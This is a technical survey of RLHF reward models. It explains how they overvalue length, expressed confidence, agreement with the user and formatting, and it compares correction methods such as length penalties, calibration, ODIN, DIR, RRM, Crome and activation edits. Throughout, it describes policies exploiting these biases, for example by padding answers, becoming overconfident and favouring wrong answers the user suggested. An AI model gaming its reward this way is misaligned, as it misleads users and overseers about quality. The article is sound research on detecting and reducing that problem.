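# Whether reward models track true quality after correction for length and other spurious features

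## Reward models, the features they overvalue, and what true quality means

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into conversational assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the technique into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Current training pipelines also include other stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Developers still use the learned score for tone, style and other qualities that people want in a response but can't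 write down as a rule.

The score also changes with spurious features, which are properties that don't make a response better, such as padding. A correction is any change to a reward model's data, training, internals or output meant to make the score depend less on such a feature. Whether a corrected score tracks quality depends on how the model produces it, how developers use it and what they count as quality.

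### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of pairs. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

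$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance.

In the usual design, a small linear layer reads the language model's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs the score. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, most strongly where the model has the order wrong. The loss does not include the raters' reasons, so if the chosen responses tend to be both more accurate and longer, the model can lower its loss by picking up on accuracy,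 length, or a mixture of both.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the comparisons fix the score only up to a constant for each prompt. If you added 100 to every score on one prompt and nothing on the next, the model would fit the data equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent in *Direct Preference Optimization* when they differ only by some function of the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean the first response is better. For the same reason, a correlation between score and length pooled over all prompts mixes these arbitrary constants with how the reward model scores long answers. The within-prompt correlation avoids this because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

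### Two uses of the score

In best-of-N selection, a system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y^1,\dots,y^N\}} r(x,y)$$

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model itself unchanged, but selection moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily produce. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. The standard measure of the shift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL divergence for best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Drawing more samples provides more good responses to select from, but, as *How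 to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out, it also raises the chance that one of them has an inflated score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. The model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

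$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it has seen, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution, in which the starting probability of each response grows or shrinks exponentially with its score:

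$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A constant added to every score on a prompt cancels out of this solution too, but the effect of a spurious feature does not. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). If the reward model scores the longer one only 0.2 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

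Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-N approaches the optimum of this same objective for large N, a result cited in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025). But best-of-N needs only the right order among responses to one prompt, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every score by some factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can still train different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Testing how a corrected reward model ranks responses therefore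 tests the correction only for best-of-N.

### How length became the standard case

Researchers had noticed for years that responses grew longer after RLHF, and had mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In 2023 they began to look at the reward model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 responses with an ordinary reward model and found that the scores rose strongly with length. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sentence containing the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". The model trained on the ordinary reward writes a longer sentence about car repairs and adds the proverb at the end.

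Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). Average response length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They then sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward improved within each bin, where length hardly varies. These improvements accounted for only 2 per cent of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where the starting responses were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow.

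In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, $1 - |\text{len}(y)/L - 1|$, which peaks when a response $y$ reaches a target length $L$. They kept the KL penalty and trained as before. The table shows how often responses from each trained model beat those of the starting model.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 samples, no training |
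|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length thus reproduced nearly all of the apparent improvement. The improvement may not be real, because the judges were language models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length. But that bias can't fully explain the result, since on WebGPT and RLCD the length-only policy wrote shorter responses than the longest-of-8 baseline and still won more often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty contributed, because padding by repetition would move the policy far from its starting point, while more descriptive writing would not. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of win rate can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from one that only measures length, but it doesn't show that the longer responses were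 worthless.

The raters' choices alone don't explain why the scores depend so strongly on length. Always picking the longer response would have matched the preference labels only 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 60 on Stack and 63 on RLCD. Yet the average within-prompt correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced the amplification to the training examples. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the minority on which they became confident were largely pairs where the longer response had won. Their confident errors came overwhelmingly from favouring the longer response.

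### The other documented features

Length has received so much attention partly because it is easy to count. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into trained models, and considers both easier to detect and reduce than most. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of several other biases from tests of five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

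Expressed confidence raises the score. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Agreement with the user also raises the score. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they gave a higher score to a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Answer position matters when a response chooses from a list of options, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent across positions. The last feature is model-specific style, or how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. Its correlation with the score averages only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reaches 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

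### Three meanings of true quality

Studies in this field don't share a definition of true quality. It can mean rater preference, which is the response a rater picks under ordinary working conditions. It can also mean considered expert judgement, which is what someone who knows the subject concludes when they have time to think, or checkable correctness, which is whether the answer passes a test that doesn't depend on opinion.

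Which response is best can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a student asks how to find the original price of a jacket that costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. The first response, in several confident, neatly formatted paragraphs, adds 20 per cent to £80 and gets £96. The second says only, "£100, because you add the 20 back on." The third explains that £80 is four fifths of the original price, so the student should divide by 0.8, and leaves the division to the student. A hurried rater could easily pick the first. An automatic check of the final figure would pass only the second, which has the right number by luck because it treats 20 per cent as £20. A maths teacher would probably rank the third highest and might well rank the second lowest.

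Bradley-Terry training teaches a reward model only to predict rater preference. Lambert stresses that the chosen response in a pair is often better than the alternative without being correct. For some prompts, correctness doesn't apply, and his example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, mostly use questions with known answers in their measurements, and they acknowledge that many important open-ended tasks have no such answers. Singhal and colleagues' win rates are based on simulated rater preferences.

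Which features count as spurious also depends on the standard chosen. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious when the expected true reward doesn't change with it once the prompt and the other measured features are held fixed. Applying this definition requires knowing what the true reward is. If it is rater preference and raters like padding, then padding is part of quality and a reward model that favors it has learned its target well, but favoring padding is an error if the true reward is correctness.

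### Three answers

One view is that correction works well enough to use. Fein and colleagues removed a single direction associated with length from the reward models' internal activations. This is a linear correction, as is subtracting a multiple of the feature from the score. For responses to general instructions, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues do not claim similar success for agreement with the user or for model-specific style, which they regard as too entangled with useful signals for this kind of correction.

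Correction can also move the problem to other features, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. Responses got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Fein, Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both this paper and the more optimistic one, so the two are less opposed than their results suggest. The optimistic results come from scoring and selecting responses, whereas this one comes from training a policy.

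The remaining answer is that length partly reflects quality, so correcting for it does harm. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer response may be more informative, and Fein and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues that separates a response's desirability from its information density instead of treating length as mere noise. Reward models already in use show signs of this overcorrection. Fein and colleagues tested several newer models whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards verbosity. These models now penalise verbosity, and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

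## How reward models are corrected

Every correction method risks overcorrection because none can measure true quality. A developer can measure how the score changes with length, but not how much of that change reflects better quality. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about how the feature being corrected for relates to quality.

### A fixed price for length

The simplest correction charges every response for its length:

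$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) calls this penalty broadly adopted and sets $\alpha$ to 0.001 per character in its comparisons, or roughly 0.006 per English word. Singhal and colleagues had earlier based the coefficient on the standard deviation of the reward. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes its own correction, argues that the penalty needed to cancel the correlation between reward and length depends on their covariance. That covariance changes during reinforcement learning as the policy's responses change, so a penalty that cancels the correlation at the start of training may not do so at the end.

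A fixed penalty per word is right only if each extra word inflates the score by the same amount, regardless of the prompt or the length of the response. Suppose response A has 400 words and a reward of 3.0, while response B has 200 words and a reward of 2.6. At 0.003 points per word, A loses 1.2 points and B loses 0.6, which leaves them with 1.8 and 2.0. The ranking reverses, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the predicted chance that a rater prefers A falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent. Any penalty above 0.002 points per word would reverse the ranking, since A leads by 0.4 points and is 200 words longer.

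The reversal is right if A's extra 200 words are padding and the reward model actually added 0.003 points for each of them. Those words then added 0.6 points to A's score, which is more than A's lead.

But if the slope came from a dataset in which longer responses were also somewhat better, part of it reflects quality. If that part is half, only 0.0015 points per word are spurious, the correct scores are 2.4 for A and 2.3 for B, and A should have stayed ahead. The slope could also be correct on average but wrong for this pair, if the reward model raises the score a lot over the first 200 words and hardly at all after that. And if the model is one of the newer ones that penalise verbosity, A scored higher despite its length, and the correction makes an existing error worse.

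To tell which of these cases applies, you would have to look beyond the word counts and scores at what the extra words contribute, for instance by cutting the padding from A and scoring the shorter version. If responses are judged on checkable correctness and only A has the right answer, the reversal is wrong regardless of the slope.

### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed slope with one estimated from the reward model's own scores. They treat each score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on length:

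$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bias, they take a batch of responses that the model has already scored and work out the typical score $\hat r$ at each length. They then subtract the difference between the two typical scores from the gap between two responses:

$$\hat\Delta^{*} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

Huang and colleagues first estimate $\hat r$ as a plain average over responses of similar length. The range of lengths must be wide enough to include enough responses but narrow enough not to blur real differences in the bias. Their main version uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to a set fraction of the batch, giving the most weight to the responses nearest in length, and takes the line's value at that length as the typical score. It then repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to responses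 far from the curve. The procedure needs no preference labels or retraining, and they report that it handles 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

If 400-word responses in the batch typically score 2.9 and 200-word responses 2.4, the correction subtracts 0.5 from A's lead of 0.4, and B wins by 0.1. If the typical scores are 2.7 and 2.5, A keeps a lead of 0.2. Because the correction uses the typical score at each length, it doesn't require the slope to be the same at every length, and it can add points back where a reward model penalises long responses.

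Huang and colleagues state three assumptions. The batch must contain enough responses across the range of lengths, and the bias must change gradually with length. The third is much more demanding:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{*} \,\big|\, |y_1| = c_1,\ |y_2| = c_2\big] = 0$$

The regression assumes that true reward does not vary with response length on average, although a particular long response can still be better than a particular short one. If the longer responses in the batch are in fact better, the regression subtracts that difference in quality along with the bias.

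Pooling responses to many prompts can also distort the fitted curve, because each prompt has its own arbitrary constant in the scores. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have low constants, the curve can slope downwards even though the reward model favours the longer response on every prompt. Fein and colleagues raise the related objection that a correction that works on a statistic pooled over prompts may not work when a system chooses among responses to one prompt.

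### Separating length from quality during training

Other researchers change how the reward model learns. Shen and colleagues had a small reward model absorb the bias while a larger one learned the rest. ODIN does something similar inside one model, by putting two linear output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. The sum of their outputs enters the Bradley-Terry loss, so the heads must explain the raters' choices between them. An additional loss divides the work:

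$$\big|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Minimising this loss pushes the quality head $r^{Q}$ towards zero correlation with length and the length head $r^{L}$ towards perfect correlation. Another term pushes the weights of the two heads towards right angles, so that they use different parts of the model's internal state. The quality head could meet both objectives by shrinking its weights to zero, so ODIN normalises the weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses the quality head as the reward.

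The quality head can capture more than quality, because it keeps everything that predicts the raters' choices without correlating with length. This could include a preference for bullet points. The loss also penalises any real correlation between quality and length. Because the Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships, a score that peaks at 300 words and falls on both sides could pass as independent of length.

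*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem. In the paper's reward models, the score rose with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. The paper's method, FiMi-RM, begins with ordinary training and deliberately lets the length bias develop. A small non-linear network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the response's length alone, encoded as 32 numbers. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. Training switches between the two models every eight steps, so the small network can fit new ways in which the score comes to depend on length.

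Zhao and colleagues count Huang and colleagues' calibration among the methods that assume a linear relation. That is a little unfair, because the calibration uses local regression, which fits short straight lines that together trace a curve. But even a perfect description of how the score varies with length would not separate length bias from the higher scores that good long answers deserve. Bu and colleagues' ALBM, which Zhao and colleagues cite, addresses a related problem. It analyses the prompt and reweights the reward accordingly, so length can count differently for different prompts.

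Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, whatever the shape of the relation, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, has this objective:

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

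The preference is the reward model's own prediction of which response wins, and $b$ is a label for the unwanted feature. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training already optimises the first term. The second term is too hard to compute directly, so DIR penalises an estimated upper bound on it. A small classifier predicts $b$ from the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. DIR penalises the reward model whenever the classifier assigns a higher probability to the true label than to labels borrowed from other pairs. The classifier and reward model continue to train together, because a weak classifier would miss information about $b$ that is still present and make the bound unreliable.

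DIR can cover anything that a developer can label, including agreement with the user and list formatting. For length, Li and colleagues found the exact number of tokens too hard to predict from the internal states, so $b$ records only which response is longer. This makes the method less general, because a response that is longer by 500 words gets the same label as one that is longer by five. If lengths were spread evenly around 300 words, a reward model that gave higher scores to responses closer to 300 words could also avoid the penalty, because the responses' distances from 300 don't show which one is longer. The method also doesn't establish that the feature is spurious. If raters chose longer responses for good reasons, the two terms conflict, and the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines how much of that preference remains.

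### Changing the training comparisons

A developer can also leave the loss nearly as it is and change the training examples. In length balancing, the developer selects pairs so that the longer response wins about as often as it loses. The developer hopes the reward model won't learn to use length if it doesn't help predict the labels. But if longer answers in the collection really are better, reaching an even split means discarding good evidence.

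Training on data in which the preferred responses are shorter may not remove length bias. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on a dataset in which the chosen responses averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. The model's scores still rose with length on a separate benchmark. They conclude that the standard training objective produces length bias by itself. However, the longer response may still have won in most pairs despite the averages, and some of the bias may have come from the underlying language model.

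In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response serves its prompt, and artifacts, which depend only on the responses. They show that if the signal and an artifact always rise and fall together in ordinary comparisons, a rule that uses only the signal predicts the same labels as a rule that uses both, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two rules.

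One correction adds responses from other prompts to the training data. Each prompt keeps its two original responses and gains four from two randomly drawn examples. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. This turns one comparison into fifteen: the original, eight between an on-topic response and a borrowed one, and six ties. For example, when the prompt is about soup, a plain answer about soup beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax, and when the prompt is about chess, the same two answers tie.

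Liu and colleagues prove that, within their causal model, this training removes the causal link from artifact to preference. The result depends on how the causal model separates signal from artifact. Whether a table is useful depends on the prompt. It helps in a comparison of phone contracts but is out of place in a letter of condolence, and a reward model can't learn this difference from ties between off-topic responses. The training data also still contains the original comparisons, with their biases. In principle, a reward model could learn to ignore formatting when both responses are off-topic and still reward it when both are on-topic.

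*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that begins by having a language model list the attributes that should determine quality for a task, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to score the improved version above the original and the original above the degraded one. A rewrite usually changes other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also places the same pair under an unrelated question and labels it a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward extra length by itself. Finally, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

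*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of spurious attributes, with Crome, which strengthens that of the intended ones. Crome's ties also weaken spurious attributes somewhat. Crome's main attraction is that nobody has to list the spurious features in advance, but it needs a list of the good ones instead. Srivastava and colleagues assume that true reward depends only on the causal attributes, and they rely on a language model to name them. If that model lists "thoroughness" as a causal attribute and pads an answer to make it more thorough, Crome will train the reward model to prefer padding.

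### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues leave the trained reward model's weights alone and edit the internal state from which it computes the score. That state, $\mathbf{h}$, is a long list of numbers. They collect it for examples with the feature and examples without it, and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{normalize}\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

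The first formula gives a direction that points from responses without the feature to responses with it. The second finds the part of a response's state that lies along that direction and removes it, completely when $\alpha = 1$. To remove several features together, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another.

For length, each pair of examples consists of a correct solution to a school maths problem and a wordier version of the same solution. The solutions average about 171 words and the wordier versions about 477. For uncertainty, each pair gives the same answer with and without an opening that says the writer isn't entirely sure. Because the answer stays the same within each pair, the method doesn't require quality to be unrelated to length across a dataset. Fein and colleagues say they want verbosity to make no difference when correctness is equal, but they aren't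 aiming for scores that ignore length altogether.

If the last layer of the reward model is linear with weights $\mathbf{w}$, removing the direction changes the score by a simple amount:

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

This correction is also a subtraction, but it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of the word count. Suppose $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is 0.3, and the internal measure is 5 for response A and 3 for B. With $\alpha = 1$, their scores fall from 3.0 and 2.6 to 1.5 and 1.7, and the ranking reverses. If A's 400 words are dense with information and the internal measure is only 3.5, its score becomes 1.95 and it stays ahead. In a reward model that penalises verbosity, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is negative, so the same operation raises the scores of verbose responses.

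The correction depends on the direction representing verbosity and little else. If the wordier solutions used to build it also explain more steps, the direction will partly represent that too. A direction found in maths answers also may not match verbosity in other writing. Fein and colleagues note that the choice of examples matters for open-ended tasks, and for one test they built a new length direction from general instructions.

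### Editing neurons and learned features

A feature that influences the score through many parts of the network may not be confined to one direction in the final state. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead edit individual neurons throughout the model. Their method, CIRM, covers length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They use 500 benchmark examples to correlate each neuron's activation with each feature, then select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they hold those neurons at their median values. This is meant to show what two responses would score if they were alike in these respects.

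In one example, a reward model scores two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer one, which has bold text and an invented "autumn hormone", scores −3.031, and the short, correct one scores −3.047. With the selected neurons fixed, the longer one drops to −3.125 and the correct one to −3.063, so the correct one now scores higher.

Shinoda and colleagues edit less than 2 per cent of the neurons, but they choose them by correlation alone. If the longer responses among the 500 are also better, some neurons that track quality will correlate with length too, and the method will freeze them. The method also requires choosing how many neurons to freeze for each feature. There are 16,807 possible combinations of these numbers, and an automated search tries 100 of them.

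Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use sparse autoencoders to look for units with more specific meanings than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a model's internal state as a mixture of many features, only a few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds the state from that mixture. To find the features that respond to formatting, they generate 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown (the markup behind headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain text. They favour features whose activation is much higher for the Markdown version, and consistently so across pairs. They set the top ten to zero, rebuild the state and run the rest of the reward model on the result.

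Matching the wording makes the selected features less likely to track quality, at least where formatting doesn't help the reader. But the autoencoders rebuild the model's internal state imprecisely. They were trained on the original language model, before it became a reward model, and Sun and colleagues found that they reproduce the state reasonably well only in the first ten layers. Even there, rebuilding it changed scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. A shift shared by all responses wouldn't affect the ranking, but one that differs between them could change it for reasons unrelated to formatting.

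### Choosing which features to correct

Most of these methods require the developer to decide beforehand which feature is the problem. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a set of corrections and uses each new dataset to select which to apply. It first trains an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the reward model's internal states for chosen and rejected responses. It reserves one of the encoder's coordinates for each attribute on a list that includes length, confidence and agreement with the user. It trains each coordinate to track its attribute using measured differences, such as word counts, and sets the coordinate's direction using rewrites that strengthen or weaken the attribute.

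For each attribute, they then find the direction in which the internal state varies along with that coordinate, and reduce the reward head's weight in that direction. With $\mathbf{c}$ for the direction, scaled to length one, and $\mathbf{w}$ for the head's weights, the edit is:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c})\,\mathbf{c}$$

BiasReducer's weight edit has the same effect on the score as Fein and colleagues' projection along $\mathbf{c}$ with $\alpha = \lambda$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is because removing a direction from the weights that read a state gives the same result as removing it from the state. BiasReducer differs in how it finds the direction and sets the strength. It chooses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount.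 Those comparisons come from the same kind of preference data as the rest, so if raters rewarded a spurious feature, the accuracy limit partly preserves that feature's effect on the score.

Given a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the original score varies with each one and how much the prepared edit would change the scores. One variant applies the top-ranked edit and another combines several. Neither variant requires labels showing which responses are better. This makes the method easy to use, but BiasReducer may select length for correction even in a dataset where the longer answers really are better, because a sound reward model's scores will vary strongly with length there.

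The table sets out where each method acts, which features it covers and what has to be true for it to work as intended.

| Method | Point of intervention | Features covered | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | Finished score | Length | Every extra word inflates the score by the same amount |
| Post-hoc calibration | Finished score | Mainly length; other measurable features possible | Average true quality does not vary with the feature |
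| ODIN | Training loss and reward head | Length | Quality has no linear correlation with length |
| FiMi-RM | Training loss | Length | Any part of the score that length predicts is bias |
| DIR | Training loss | Labelled features, including length, agreement and format | Good preferences are independent of the label |
| Length-balanced data | Training data | Length | The model won't learn a feature that doesn't predict the labels |
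| RRM | Training data | Features whose value doesn't depend on the prompt | Only real quality depends on the prompt |
| Crome | Training data | Spurious features in general, without a list | A language model can name what matters for quality and alter it cleanly |
| Difference-of-means projection | Final activations | Length, uncertainty, answer position | One direction holds the feature and little of quality |
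| CIRM | Neurons throughout the model | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | Neurons that follow the feature carry little else |
| SteerRM | Autoencoder features in early layers | Mainly Markdown formatting | Formatting has its own features, and rebuilding the state does little harm |
| BiasReducer | Weights of the reward head | A predefined list, including length, confidence and agreement | An attribute with a strong influence on the score needs correcting |

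## What a linear correction leaves behind in theory

A linear correction removes a straight-line trend, so how well it works depends on how much of a feature's influence is linear. This is easy to check with invented scores, because you specify both the true quality and what goes into the score.

Lamparth and colleagues give the name linear reliance to the quantity that such a correction targets. Put the measured features of a response, such as its length and expressed confidence, into a list $\Phi$. Linear reliance is the set of coefficients in the best straight-line prediction of the score $r$ from all of them together:

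$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

The averages run over some chosen collection of responses. Each coefficient gives the change in the predicted score when one feature rises by a unit and the other listed features stay the same. If length $L$ is the only feature and its average is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary slope $b = \text{Cov}(r,L)/\text{Var}(L)$. Subtracting $bL$ from the score then gives

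$$\text{Cov}(r - bL,\; L) = \text{Cov}(r,L) - b\,\text{Var}(L) = 0$$

The corrected score therefore has zero correlation with length. Independence is a much stronger condition, because it requires the scores to have the same distribution at every length.

The examples below concern responses to a single prompt, so the arbitrary constant that each prompt adds to the scores doesn't matter. (For several prompts, Lamparth and colleagues give a version of linear reliance that first subtracts each prompt's average.) Length, $L$, is normally distributed and standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, then $L = 2$ means 500 words. True quality, $q$, is independent of the other features unless stated otherwise.

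### Curvature

Suppose the reward model's bonus for length grows faster as responses get longer:

$$r = q + L + \tfrac{1}{2}(L^2 - 1)$$

The squared term has no linear trend, because it has the same value at equal distances above and below the average length. The slope is therefore 1, and subtracting $L$ leaves $q + \frac{1}{2}(L^2-1)$. The corrected score has zero correlation with length, but a 300-word response still loses half a point for its length, while a 100-word or 500-word response gains 1.5 points and a 600-word response gains 4. A third of the variance that length added to the original scores remains.

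The slope also depends on which responses the developer used to estimate it. If a policy starts writing responses that average 400 words, with the same spread as before, the slope of the corrected score goes from 0 back to 1. For a similar score with a stronger curve, Lamparth and colleagues estimate a slope of 1.0 from a collection with average lengths, but −1.4 from one whose responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, so subtracting the second slope adds a bonus for length. They simulated optimisation with each correction, using the same reward model and starting policy. True quality fell by 0.10 with the correction based on average lengths and rose by 0.14 with the one based on short responses. The accidental bonus helped because longer responses from that starting policy happened to be slightly better, but it also raised another spurious feature by 0.21.

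The remaining nonlinear effect of length can change the policy without changing its average length. With the corrected score above and a KL coefficient of $\beta = 2$, the exact solution of the training objective keeps the average at 300 words but doubles the variance of length, so the policy writes more very long and very short responses. At $\beta = 1$ or below, the objective has no solution, because the bonus for extreme lengths grows at least as fast as the penalty for moving towards them.

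The local regression that Huang and colleagues use and the small network that Zhao and colleagues train can both fit a curve, so they could remove the squared term and make the average score the same at every length. But the scores could still be more spread out at some lengths than at others. Suppose short and long responses both average 0 after correction, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the extra spread is pure error. A long response is then about 50 times as likely as a short one to score above 3, so the top-scoring responses would still be mostly long.

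### Correlated features

Now suppose the score depends on both length and expressed confidence $C$, also standardised:

$$r = q + L + C, \qquad \text{Corr}(L, C) = -0.4$$

A negative correlation is plausible because hedges such as "I may be wrong about this" make a response longer and less confident. A regression on length alone gives a slope of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The reward model actually adds a full point per standard deviation of length, but longer responses also lose points for sounding less confident, which hides part of the bonus. Subtracting $0.6L$ leaves

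$$r' = q + 0.4L + C$$

After the correction, the score's correlation with length is zero, because the remaining bonus for length exactly cancels the points that longer responses lose for being less confident. But if two responses are equally good and equally confident, the longer one still scores higher, by 0.4 points per standard deviation of length.

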